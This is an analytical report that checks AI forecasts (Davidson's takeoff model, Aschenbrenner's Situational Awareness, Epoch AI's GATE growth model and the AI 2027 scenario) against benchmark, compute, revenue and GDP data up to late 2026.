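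Together, the errors make a large difference to the level of effective compute. Davidson took the largest training run so far to be about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. In the model, this grows fivefold a year for four years, reaching about 2 × 10^27 by the end of 2026. GPT-4 used between 8 × 10^24 and 4 × 10^25 FLOP, according to the Epoch AI estimates that Aschenbrenner cites. If effective compute has grown twelvefold a year from the middle of that range, it is now about 2 × 10^29, a hundred times the model's figure. Companies no longer publish enough to confirm that the twelvefold rate has held since early 2025.

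### Has AI reached 20% of tasks?

Davidson's thresholds count algorithmic improvements from 2020 onwards, so the gains made before GPT-4 add roughly another order of magnitude. That puts the frontier near 2 × 10^30, a fiftieth of the 10^32 that 20% of tasks would require under the best guess. At the same rate of growth, it would reach 10^32 in mid-2028. But that threshold is a guess, and the direct evidence suggests that AI may reach 20% sooner, or has already done so.

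The definition makes this hard to check. The full *Takeoff speeds report* weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Cognitive" tasks include the thinking parts of manual jobs, such as a plumber's diagnosis of a leak. AI can "readily" perform a task if adapting the work to AI would be profitable and take an organisation less than a year. AI can "readily automate" the task only if there is also enough computing power to replace everyone who does it. The report says that most of these quantities are not straightforward to measure.

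Two tests of real work come closest, and their results are far apart. In GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of office tasks from many occupations, experts compare the AI's work with a professional's. GPT-5.4 scored about 83%, according to Edison's (2026) two-year scorecard of Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*. On the Remote Labor Index, which uses whole freelance projects, the best success rate in July was 16.1%.

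These scores conflict less than they appear to. If a project had ten independent parts and an AI had an 83% chance of completing each one, it would complete the whole project about 16% of the time. Real projects don't divide so neatly, but the example shows why the size of the task matters. Davidson's tasks are the smallest parts of a job, so GDPval is the closer match. But GDPval supplies the instructions and files that an employee would often have to find, and it covers little of what plumbers or nurses have to think about. On the other hand, Davidson's definition allows an organisation a year to adapt its work to the AI, and neither test does.

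Davidson's model can also be checked against AI research itself. His formula gives the boost to research from automating a share of its tasks, so it can also be used to estimate that share from the boost. Kwa's central estimate of Anthropic's labour uplift, about 2.5, implies that AI does between 26% and 60% of the research tasks there. The uplift of 3.7 that corresponds to METR's November assessment implies 35% to 73%. Davidson expected AI research to be somewhat easier to automate than the rest of the economy. In his example, AI could do 40% of research tasks when it could do 20% of all tasks. Anthropic may therefore have automated about as much of its research as the model expects of a leading company at the start of takeoff. However, the calculation treats all of AI's help as tasks taken over from people, and part of the gain may come from people doing their own tasks better.

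AI has probably passed 20% for work that people do entirely on a computer. It may not have done so for the whole economy, because the thinking parts of physical jobs carry a lot of weight and hardly anyone tests AI on them. If AI reached 20% in 2026 and the gap is four orders of magnitude, a twelvefold yearly increase would close it in a little under four years. If the doubled pace that METR estimated for Anthropic held across the frontier, it would take about two years.

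### How wide is the gap?

The reviewer thought that Davidson had probably underestimated the gap. Some of the report's evidence measures the gap within one field, such as the difference in compute between a poor Go program and a champion. The reviewer objected that takeoff depends on the difference between the easiest valuable task for AI and the hardest, which usually come from different fields. Several of the estimates were also minimums. If one minimum is two orders of magnitude and another is four, the sensible conclusion is that the gap is at least four, but Davidson's method was closer to averaging them.

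The uneven record since 2023 supports this objection. METR's time horizons for software and for visual computer use differ by a factor of 40 to 100, which is five to seven doublings, or about two years of progress at the rate since 2023. Effective compute grows by roughly two orders of magnitude in that time. If just two kinds of computer work are that far apart, a gap of only one order of magnitude for the whole economy, the low end of Davidson's range, now looks unlikely. The Remote Labor Index is further evidence of a wide gap, since AI still fails most of its freelance projects while scoring close to 100% on very hard mathematics.

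The reviewer also gave reasons why AI research might be automated early in the crossing of the gap. Much of the work is coding, a computer can often check the result, and AI companies have strong reasons to change how they work. Anthropic's experience fits that description. If AI research is among the first kinds of work to be automated, its automation starts to speed up further progress sooner, and takeoff is shorter than the size of the gap alone would suggest.

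### Reasoning models and the missing jump

The same reviewer warned that the model could not account for a new kind of technique. In the model, the same amount of effective compute always gives the same capability, and software adds to effective compute only gradually. The reviewer thought that chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a language model to write out intermediate steps before answering, was a different kind of advance that measures of algorithmic efficiency could not capture. Another trick like it, the reviewer wrote, might push AI "rapidly over the finish line in the next few years".

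Reasoning models are chain-of-thought turned into a training method, so the reviewer was right about the kind of advance to expect. The initial jump was modest, at about nine months' progress, and the steeper slope that followed mattered more. After two years, the reasoning models' trend line on the ECI was about 21 points above the older line's projection, or three and a half years of progress at the older pace. Part of that gap may have other causes, since the speedup may have begun before the first reasoning model.

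Davidson had given about a 6% chance to a substantial discontinuity around human level, defined as a single jump worth more than ten years of progress at previous rates. Reasoning models fell far short of that, so the assumption of continuous progress held up. The assumption of a fixed conversion from effective compute to capability held up less well, because the relationship between compute and benchmark scores changed around 2024.

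The report described something close to reasoning models. Davidson noted that letting an AI think for longer can make up for less training, and cited an OpenAI result in which generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best helped as much as using a model 30 times larger. The report suggested that this effect could reduce the training needed for full automation by one to three orders of magnitude, or more, and bring full automation forward by about five years. But the default run left the effect out. The reviewer rated this omission a severe fault because the results were so sensitive to the effect and companies were so likely to use the technique. Even with the effect included, Davidson's model would have covered only the benefit of thinking for longer, and not the gain from training AIs to use that time well.

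### Aschenbrenner's simpler count

Aschenbrenner made his forecast in June 2024, after a year in which frontier models had hardly improved. From GPT-2 to GPT-4, training compute grew 3,000- to 10,000-fold, and better algorithms added the equivalent of another one or two orders of magnitude, for a total of 4.5 to 6. Aschenbrenner likened the progress of language models over those four years to going from a preschooler to a bright high-school student. He expected compute and algorithms each to keep adding about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly five in total between GPT-4's release and the end of 2027. He argued that another jump of the same size would make it "strikingly plausible" that AI could do the work of an AI researcher.

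Aschenbrenner's figure for software progress, about 3.2-fold a year, is close to the recorded rate and more than twice Davidson's figure. His forecast leaves out production functions, a wake-up in investment and research feedback, but these omissions made little difference to its accuracy while AI still did only a small share of research.

The count leaves out what Aschenbrenner called "unhobbling", changes that let people use abilities a model already has. Examples include training on human feedback, access to tools, and software that lets several copies of a model plan and check each other's work. Situational Awareness reports that such software raised the share of real programming problems solved from about 2% to between 14% and 23%. Aschenbrenner expected further such changes to turn chatbots into agents that could work alone on a project for weeks.

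The essay was most specific about thinking time. In mid-2024, models could reason coherently for a few hundred tokens (word fragments), comparable to a few minutes of human thinking. Millions of tokens would be comparable to several months of work. Aschenbrenner suggested that a little reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from trial and error, might teach models to plan and correct their mistakes. In a study of the board game Hex, 1.2 orders of magnitude more thinking made up for one order of magnitude less training. If language models behaved similarly, four orders of magnitude more thinking would be equivalent to about three orders of magnitude more training, roughly the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

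OpenAI released its first reasoning model three months later. Aschenbrenner's prediction of these gains was the best technical prediction in the essay, and it included the mechanism that Davidson's default run had left out. But he gave no date or yearly rate for the gains and called them the hardest part to quantify, so the prediction was not a forecast of scores.

Nathan Delisle audited the numbers in June 2025. In Edison's summary, Delisle found the pace "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the line. The largest training clusters had 100,000 to 150,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with about 300,000 on Aschenbrenner's path. For algorithms, Delisle considered anything from 0.2 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year plausible. That range would fit a forecast of twice or half the progress almost as well, so the audit only weakly supports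 the algorithmic part of the count.

Harris (*How did Leopold do?*, 2026) used Claude to check Aschenbrenner's essay against evidence up to March 2026. Infrastructure investment and algorithmic efficiency were both ahead of the essay's predictions. Benchmark scores had broadly met them, but the shocking leap the essay described had not arrived, nor had an AI that a company could treat like a new colleague. Aschenbrenner also expected open models to fall well behind the frontier. Edison counts this as the clearest error, since Chinese open models were only three to six months behind in June 2026. Edison's scorecard draws on both earlier reviews and is partly AI-written, so the three assessments are not independent.

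Revenue was the weakest of the quantitative predictions. Aschenbrenner expected revenue to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026, doubling every six months, which implies about $70 billion in March. Harris put the best figure at $60 billion, only a month or two behind that forecast. Edison cites reports of about $25 billion for OpenAI that spring, which is about nine months behind. The result depends heavily on whose revenue counts as AI revenue. Even $100 billion would be 1% of the $10 trillion a year that Davidson associated with AI able to automate 20% of tasks, but Davidson's figure assumes companies use AI wherever it is profitable.

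Aschenbrenner's forecast puts full automation in 2027, and Davidson's puts it in 2044. Most of the 17-year difference comes from how fast they assume effective compute grows. At the observed rate, and with no help from AI research, the frontier would reach Davidson's threshold of 10^36 FLOP around 2032. The remaining five years come from Aschenbrenner's lower threshold of five orders of magnitude above GPT-4, which is about 2 × 10^31 FLOP in Davidson's units, or about 50,000 times less than 10^36. The frontier is about one order of magnitude below Aschenbrenner's threshold and should reach it around the end of 2027. Edison will mark the prediction wrong on 1 January 2028 if no system has automated a "meaningful fraction" of AI research engineering by then, but has yet to define "meaningful".

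## What did economic growth models predict for these years?

Epoch AI's GATE model gave the highest near-term numbers. With its default settings, it predicted about $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025 and 23% growth in world output in 2027. Actual investment was a small fraction of that, and world output has shown no sign of such growth. Most other growth models imply an acceleration too slow to distinguish from no effect in a few years of GDP data.

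### Why the remaining tasks matter most

Growth economists usually treat AI as one more stage of automation, after steam, electricity and semiconductors. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) models production as many tasks, which machines take over one by one while people do the rest. The tasks complement each other, so a builder who gets architectural drawings for free still needs bricklayers.

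The basic result is a version of Baumol's cost disease. As automated tasks become cheap, they make up a shrinking share of costs, and the other tasks increasingly determine how fast the economy grows. Aghion and colleagues conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on essential work that is hard to improve. Similarly, AI that generates ideas could in principle make growth explode, but a few research steps that stay slow can prevent it.

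A formula shows how strong this limit is. Suppose AI has automated a share f of all tasks and supplies unlimited labour for them, everyone else moves to the remaining tasks, and the stock of buildings and machinery stays fixed. With GATE's default values, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f)^1.65

Automating 10% of tasks raises output by at most 19%, automating 30% raises it by 80%, and automating half roughly triples it. Automating 90% raises output only about 45-fold, even with unlimited labour. The size of these gains depends on how easily one task can replace another and on how much of production depends on labour.

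The formula also shows why automation need not speed up growth. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks every year, output grows by a steady 3.4% a year. For output to grow by 20% a year, they would have to take over about 10% of the remaining tasks a year. Jones, in *AI and Our Economic Future*, points out that US growth has stayed near 2% a year for 150 years. Desktop computers have 100 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but their users' productivity has not risen in proportion.

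### The case for explosive growth

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as about ten times the usual rate in today's richest economies, or roughly 30% a year. The main argument for it is that companies can manufacture AI workers. Doubling both workers and machines roughly doubles output. The human population doesn't grow just because output does, but an AI workforce could.

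Suppose a digital worker costs $50,000 in chips and earns $50,000 a year after running costs. If the owners reinvest half the earnings, they can add 50% to the workforce each year. If 30% of the chips wear out each year, the workforce still grows by 20%. Some of these workers would also do research that makes the others more productive, which would raise growth further.

Critics answer that physical limits, or a shortage of inputs such as land, would soon stop explosive growth. Erdil and Besiroglu found many of these objections weak because they lacked numbers. A limit matters here only if it takes effect before growth reaches 30%. Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even, but they warned against much confidence in that estimate because it applies economic models to conditions in which nobody has tested them.

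### How GATE works

GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous) combines this task-based economics with a compute-centric model of AI. Epoch AI released it in March 2025 with a technical paper, *GATE* (2025). The model has three modules.

The compute module turns money into effective compute. Investment can buy chips or pay for research into better chips and algorithms, which follows the same kind of law as software progress in Davidson's model. Better algorithms improve every chip already in use, while better chip designs help only with new purchases. About 30% of chips wear out each year. Buying quickly also costs extra, because factories and suppliers take time to expand:

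spending = V/8 × [(1 + 2x)^4 − 1]

V is the value of the existing chips at ordinary prices, and x is the yearly addition as a share of that stock. Adding 10% in a year costs about a third more than the ordinary price, and adding 100% costs ten times as much as the ordinary price.

The automation module uses effective compute to calculate the share of tasks, including physical ones, that AI can do. Measured with 2025 algorithms, this share starts at 10%, begins to rise at about 10^30.6 FLOP, and reaches 100% at 10^36.5 FLOP, gaining 15 percentage points with each order of magnitude. Letting AI think for longer can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute, though the AI then needs much more compute to run. With this substitution, the share starts to rise once the largest training run reaches about 10^28 FLOP.

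In the production module, digital and human workers combine with ordinary capital to produce output. An imaginary planner divides the output between consumption and investment to give the average household the best lifetime consumption. By default, the planner knows that AI will eventually automate everything. Productivity outside AI stays constant, so the model leaves out ordinary technical progress and any help that AI gives to other sciences.

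### A quarter of world output

In *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), the planner immediately invests 24% of world output in AI, which gives the $25 trillion figure for 2025. The technical paper puts the world's gross saving at about 27% of output, so AI would take nearly all of it. The reward would also be very large, because AI would eventually do the work for which people worldwide now earn about $50 trillion a year.

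The planner in GATE accepts very poor value for money in exchange for speed. The model starts from compute investment of $200 billion in 2024. Raising that 125-fold to $25 trillion, and spending all of it on chips, would buy only about four times as many chips in the first year.

Growth in the default run can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks, and it passes 30% a year when AI has automated 50% to 70%. Potlogea and Ho also tried a more cautious version in which research yields less, investors see an even chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and workers cannot switch to other tasks. Growth still reached 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

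Epoch AI warned against taking GATE's numbers literally. Potlogea and Ho called 23% growth in 2027 "extremely unlikely". The launch announcement, also titled *GATE* (2025), recommends using the results only as a qualitative description. The model's documentation says the results depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch AI's own forecasts. The *Epoch impact report 2025* lists calibration with real-world data as future work. A wrong number from GATE is therefore weak evidence about Epoch AI's judgement, but it can still show which parts of the model need changing.

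### What the economy did instead

If AI investment had doubled in both 2025 and 2026, it would have reached $800 billion, about a thirtieth of GATE's $25 trillion figure for 2025. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, among the most of any AI developer, and more than 600 companies would have to spend that much to reach $25 trillion. US investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4% in the third quarter of 2026 (Wiseman, 2026, *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). At that rate, a 125-fold increase, from $200 billion to $25 trillion, would take 15 years.

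US output grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, up from 2.2% in the second quarter (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). The average since 1947 is 3.1%. The government had first estimated 3.4%, and Brown attributes the revision partly to spending on AI infrastructure and software.

Such spending is poor evidence of automation, because a new data centre adds to GDP before any AI runs in it. The spending also adds less to GDP than its size suggests. Much of it went on imported equipment, which adds nothing to US output, according to Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), a study of the national accounts, reaches the same conclusion.

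Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a better measure. It rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter, but by only 0.3% in manufacturing, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Quarterly figures are erratic. Over the full year, productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*.

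That is far too small for an economy that had quickly started using AI for many new tasks. Under the earlier formula, raising the share of automated tasks from 10% to 20% could increase output by as much as 21%. AI may already be able to do 20% of cognitive tasks, but GATE also includes physical tasks, and companies have to adopt AI before it affects output.

### Why investment fell so far short

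Adjustment costs can't explain the gap, because GATE already includes very steep ones. Uncertainty among investors explains part of it. When Potlogea and Ho combined lower returns to research with an even chance that automation would stop at 30% of tasks, initial investment fell from 24% of world output to 15%, which is still more than $16 trillion. Lower returns to research alone made hardly any difference.

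Slow adoption is a better explanation for the missing output than for the missing investment. In GATE, automating a task requires only a capable AI and enough chips, whereas a real company also has to reorganise its work and may have to wait for regulators. But at the model's 5% discount rate, a five-year delay reduces the present value of a benefit by only about a fifth. The delay would matter more to investors who demand higher returns, though probably not enough to explain an investment gap this large.

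GATE's investment figure is most likely so high because the model assumes a planner who counts every household's gains as a return on investment and can redirect the world's savings at will. Real AI companies compete with each other, so their customers keep much of the benefit, and companies that tried to borrow $25 trillion would drive up interest rates. GATE has no interest rates, wages or prices. Its figure is better read as what such a planner would choose if certain of full automation than as a forecast of what companies will do.

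Potlogea and Ho could not identify the main cause of the gap, but they took it as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. It is unclear from the record whether they are right, since low investment could mean either that investors are too cautious or that GATE's estimate of the rewards is too high. Still, the low investment explains much of the missing growth, because the forecast for 2027 depends on huge spending beforehand.

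### Models fitted to data

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, fitted a growth model to the history of automation in the United States. They found that the productivity of capital, such as machines and computers, has improved at least 5 percentage points a year faster than the rest of productivity. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. When they extended the model to the automation of both goods and ideas, growth accelerated, but "remarkably" slowly, because people still had to do some of the tasks. They marked the January 2026 version as very preliminary.

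Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) criticises a growth model in which, by the post's account, even the fastest scenario reaches only 13% growth by 2040. The blogger expects at least 30%, because they expect automation to come sooner. A 2026 model by Davidson and others also allows for faster growth. According to a summary in *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), it shows that growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances quickly enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about the speed of automation, which GDP reflects only after companies have adopted the technology.

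Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) used data on AI itself in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to ask whether AI progress could keep accelerating with no further growth in human researchers or computing power. Suppose that making algorithms ten times more efficient adds 10 ECI points and makes further percentage gains four times harder to find. Those 10 points must then make research at least four times as productive, or about 15% more productive per point.

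Cunningham and colleagues' own calibration also gives a threshold of 15% per ECI point. They estimate from reports of how much AI helps engineers that the actual gain has been about 9% per point since coding agents appeared. Over 10 points, that makes research about 2.4 times as productive, too little to sustain an acceleration. They call the calculation rough and think the gain per point has been rising.

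The 9% may even be too high. It compounds to a sixfold gain over the 21 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Fable 5, whereas Kwa's central estimate of labour uplift at Anthropic was about 2.5-fold. If nearly all that uplift arose in this period, the gain would be only 4.5% per point. METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic had doubled doesn't contradict either figure, because Anthropic was also adding computing power.

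Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish narrow from broad capabilities. AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming equally useful in the rest of the economy. AI research could then accelerate sharply with little effect on GDP.

### What GDP can test

Growth models seldom predict benchmark scores, so the fairest way to test them is to compare their predicted investment and output with the actual figures. GDP data can quickly show whether a forecast of very fast growth is wrong, but they are nearly useless for comparing forecasts of slow growth. If growth varies by about 2 percentage points from year to year for reasons unrelated to AI, a three-year average is uncertain by more than 2 points in either direction. A 20-point boost from AI would be obvious within a year, but reliably detecting a 1-point boost would take about 16 years.

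The economist Daron Acemoglu expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, or under 0.2 percentage points a year. Detecting an effect that small from GDP alone would take about 400 years. The GDP figures so far therefore fit Acemoglu's forecast and the slow acceleration of Jones and Tonetti equally well. A similar problem affects measures of AI progress. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) points out that the standard equations for self-accelerating software leave out random variation, so they can't show how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth.

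Ordinary GDP growth up to 2026 is weak evidence against GATE's link between automation and output. In GATE, the largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If effective compute has grown twelvefold a year since then, it is now about 6 × 10^27, still short of the 10^28 at which GATE's automated share starts to rise. At the same pace, effective compute would pass that level in spring 2027, and AI would automate 30% of tasks around the middle of 2028. World growth still near 3% in 2029 would be much stronger evidence against GATE than the GDP figures so far.

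## How close has reality run to the AI 2027 scenario?

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, estimates that the world has moved at about 65% to 90% of the scenario's speed. The pace varies far more across individual predictions. The leading AI company's revenue has grown faster than the scenario predicted, while valuations and some benchmark scores have fallen behind. In the scenario, China's government takes over the country's AI industry, which has not happened.

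### The dated predictions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which builds AI mainly to speed up AI research. By late 2025, OpenBrain has spent $100 billion on data centres equivalent to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. It trains its public model, Agent-0, with 10^27 FLOP and the next one, Agent-1, with 4 × 10^27, compared with 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. In early 2026, Agent-1 helps OpenBrain improve its algorithms 1.5 times as fast as it would without AI, and by the end of the year the rate is about twice as fast. OpenBrain develops a superhuman coder, which does the work of the best human programmers faster and cheaply, in March 2027, and superintelligence in December.

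Many of the testable numbers in *AI 2027* are in its footnotes. Outsiders have closely checked its dated predictions for two benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld. In SWE-bench Verified, an AI must fix real faults in open-source software, and automatic tests check the result. OSWorld consists of basic computer tasks, on which a skilled non-expert scores about 70%. For early 2026, *AI 2027* also predicted 85% on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, and a score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, that would match top experts given eight hours.

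The table sets the main predictions beside what happened. The company figures refer to whichever AI developer was leading at the time.

| Quantity | Date in scenario | AI 2027 | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% (81% by the end of 2025) |
| OSWorld | Mid-2025 | 65% | About 61% in September 2025, on a revised version |
| OSWorld | Early 2026 | 80% | 75% in March 2026, on the revised version |
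| Largest training run | Late 2025 | 10^27 FLOP | Probably none much larger than GPT-4.5's, from February 2025 |
| Lead over other US companies | Late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Annualised revenue | End of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Valuation | June 2025 | $500 billion | Reached in October 2025 |
| China's lag behind the best US models | Mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 7 months |
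| 80% time horizon | End of 2026 | About 3 working weeks | On pace at the end of 2025 |
| Annualised revenue | End of 2026 | $55 billion | $68 billion in the third quarter |
| Valuation | End of 2026 | $2.5 trillion | About $1.5 trillion |
| Research speedup from AI | End of 2026 | 1.9-fold, algorithms only | 1.7-fold, all progress (inferred from METR's estimate) |

The two figures in the last row measure different things. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms, so making algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast would make overall progress only about 1.45 times as fast.

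At the end of 2025, METR's 80% time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the AI 2027 writers' timelines model, but only 0.66 times the pace of an incorrectly drawn curve they originally published. Data on time horizons since then are poor because the best models have become too capable for many of the tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

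### How a miss becomes a pace

The writers express each comparison as a pace multiplier, which is how fast reality is moving relative to the scenario. A value of 1 is on schedule and 0.5 is half speed. For a quantity that has reached a known level, the calculation is

pace multiplier = months the scenario takes to reach that level / months reality took

with both counted from the scenario's publication in April 2025.

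Valuation is a simple example. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion six months later, in October 2025. In the scenario, OpenBrain reaches $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. Dividing two to three months by six gives a multiplier between 0.33 and 0.5, depending on the day in June. The writers' own figure was 0.44.

Models had not reached the scenario's predicted score on SWE-bench Verified by the predicted date, so the multiplier has to be calculated from partial progress. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives a starting point of 72% in April 2025, a prediction of 85% by mid-2025 and a best actual score of 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. Models had therefore gained 2.5 of the predicted 13 percentage points, which gives a multiplier of about 0.2 if scores in the scenario rise in a straight line.

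This number is sensitive to timing. By the end of the year the best score was 81%, a gain of 9 of the 13 points. If "mid-2025" means the end of August, the scenario covers those 9 points in about three and a half months, while the actual gain took nine months. That doubles the multiplier to about 0.4, even with the same prediction and starting point. Short forecasts are especially sensitive because a model released one month late in a four-month forecast lowers the multiplier from 1 to 0.8.

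SWE-bench Verified also became a worse test as scores rose. A reader of the AI Futures Project posted a comment by GPT-5.4 Pro on the February grading. It cites OpenAI's finding that some tests were faulty and that models had seen some solutions in training, and a METR study in which project maintainers would have rejected about half of the fixes that passed. Faulty tests can make a model look worse than it is, while seeing solutions in training and getting credit for fixes that maintainers would reject can make it look better.

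### Why the grade rose from 65% to as much as 90%

The February 2026 grading covered 15 numerical predictions for 2025. Its headline figure was 65%, and different ways of averaging the categories gave 58% to 66%. Weighting every prediction equally gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The AI Futures Project preferred the lower figures because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute. Compute was mostly on schedule, but the team considered it a less direct sign of AI progress than capability.

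An invented example shows how much the weighting matters. Suppose the seven compute predictions came in at 100% and the other eight, divided evenly among four categories, at 55%. The average of all 15 predictions would be 76%, but the average of the five categories would be 64%. Neither method is clearly right. The compute predictions concern closely related quantities, so they aren't seven independent tests, but averaging by category can give a single uncertain estimate as much weight as all seven together.

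In August, Lifland and colleagues put the pace at about 70% to 90%, with 75% as a working figure. Part of the rise reflected faster progress. Revenue had continued to climb, and the leading companies' valuations had partly caught up. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) had already moved the team's forecasts earlier after adding several newly tested models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and switching to METR's enlarged task suite. Kokotajlo's median date for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

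The team also dropped the mid-2025 benchmark predictions and the late-2025 compute predictions from its grading, and it left out the compute budget of the leading Chinese company for lack of data. It began to estimate the research speedup from public models separately from the speedup from models used inside the companies. The two grades therefore cover different sets of predictions, and the difference between them is a poor measure of how much progress sped up.

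Dropping old predictions makes sense for measuring the current pace, because a missed score from August 2025 is weak evidence about 2026. But it makes the grade less useful as a record of forecasting skill, since the clearest numerical miss no longer counts. The changes don't all favour the writers. Removing SWE-bench Verified probably raised the grade, but removing some of the compute predictions probably lowered it, since most of those had been on schedule. In February the writers also preferred to average by category, which gave a lower grade than counting every prediction equally. Because they grade themselves, they still make many decisions, such as which quantities to include and how to group them, and the February averages show that such decisions can move the result by 20 points or more.

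### The research speedup and its moving baseline

In February, the team gave its lowest grade to AI's contribution to software research, the quantity that matters most for takeoff, putting its pace at only 17% of the scenario's. A critic of the grading argued that the 65% average came mainly from benchmarks and data centres, and so obscured the most important result.

The writers answered that the figure was low largely because they had revised their estimate of the starting point. After they wrote the scenario, METR published its first trial of AI coding tools, in which experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI. That result persuaded the writers that they had overestimated AI's usefulness in early 2025. Their estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the beginning of the year. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project said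 this "arguably" made the grade unfairly harsh.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the scenario has AI speeding up research by 20% in April 2025 and by another 15 percentage points over the following six months, while the real speedup is 5% in April and 20% in December. Measured by level, the pace is zero, because reality has only just reached the scenario's starting point. The pace is 75% when measured by growth, because reality took about eight months to gain the 15 points that the scenario gained in six.

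The level matters for judging when AI will reach a given milestone, because a lower start means a later arrival, but growth is the better guide to the current speed. A grade of 17% mixes the two, so a reader could wrongly expect AI to take six times as long over everything that follows. The grade can also change abruptly, as it did in November, when Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario.

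### Revenue ran ahead, valuations did not

Revenue is the scenario's clearest success, though its forecasts were slightly too low. OpenAI ended 2025 with annualised revenue of about $20 billion, against a forecast of $18 billion for the leading company. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026). That is an annualised rate of $68 billion, above the $55 billion forecast for the end of 2026.

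Anthropic probably reached $55 billion in annualised revenue around the middle of 2026. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026) reports nearly $4.6 billion of revenue for the whole of 2025, followed by $11.5 billion in a single quarter. If that was the second quarter of 2026, the annual rate rose from $46 billion to $68 billion between the second and third quarters. On that assumption, reaching $55 billion took about 15 months, compared with about 21 in the scenario, a pace multiplier of 1.4. The lead over the scenario may have grown since. In August, TechSpot's *Anthropic is heading toward the largest IPO ever* (2026) reported that investors expected annualised revenue of $100 billion to $120 billion by the end of the year.

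The comparison is slightly biased towards a high result because it uses the highest-earning real company at each date, OpenAI in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026, while OpenBrain is one company throughout the scenario. But $68 billion is far enough above $55 billion that modest adjustments would not change the conclusion.

AI company valuations are behind the scenario. Anthropic's initial public offering valued it at about $1.5 trillion, below an earlier expectation of $2 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). OpenAI had lowered the target for its private valuation to $1.25 trillion. The scenario's leading company is worth $1 trillion in early 2026 and $2.5 trillion by the end of the year, so it would pass $1.5 trillion around the middle of the year. On this measure, reality is moving at roughly 75% of the scenario's pace, well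 above the 44% in the February grading.

Investors are therefore paying much less for each dollar of revenue than in the scenario. OpenBrain is worth about 45 times its annualised revenue at the end of 2026, and Anthropic about 22 times. The gap was similar a year earlier, when OpenAI was worth about 25 times its revenue and OpenBrain about 55 times. Investors in the scenario may expect a takeoff that real investors doubt, or real investors may expect lower profits. Anthropic had nearly $900 billion in spending commitments when it went public, and The Straits Times described growing nervousness about the sums going into AI. The scenario's error on valuations is better evidence of what investors expect than of what AI can do.

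Revenue is also an imperfect measure of capability because, as AI Futures Project points out, it depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of training models. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps its best model, Agent-2, for internal research in January 2027. A real company that did the same could fall behind the scenario's revenue while keeping up with its research, which would make revenue a less reliable measure.

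### China, security and other events

The clearest miss among the scenario's events is China's consolidation of its AI effort. In the scenario, the Chinese leadership nationalises AI research in mid-2026 and begins to merge the best researchers into a collective led by the leading company, DeepCent. The government sends over 80% of new AI chips to a vast site at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In August, Lifland and colleagues wrote that none of this seemed to have happened. They are not China experts, but they thought they would probably have heard about it.

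The numbers in the same chapter were much more accurate. The scenario puts DeepCent about six months behind OpenBrain, and the writers cite an analysis of ECI scores that found a gap of about seven months. They still consider 12% a reasonable estimate of China's share of the world's AI computing power. They forecast the state of China's industry well but its government's response badly. Official decisions often depend on a few people and can't be extrapolated from past trends.

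In the scenario, OpenBrain is secure by mid-2026 against well-resourced criminal groups and disgruntled employees. The writers think neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has reached that level, though both may be closer if only the theft of model weights counts. Their worst numerical error in August concerned public attention to AI. The survey they used showed no increase, but they believe AI has become much more prominent and the survey was a poor measure.

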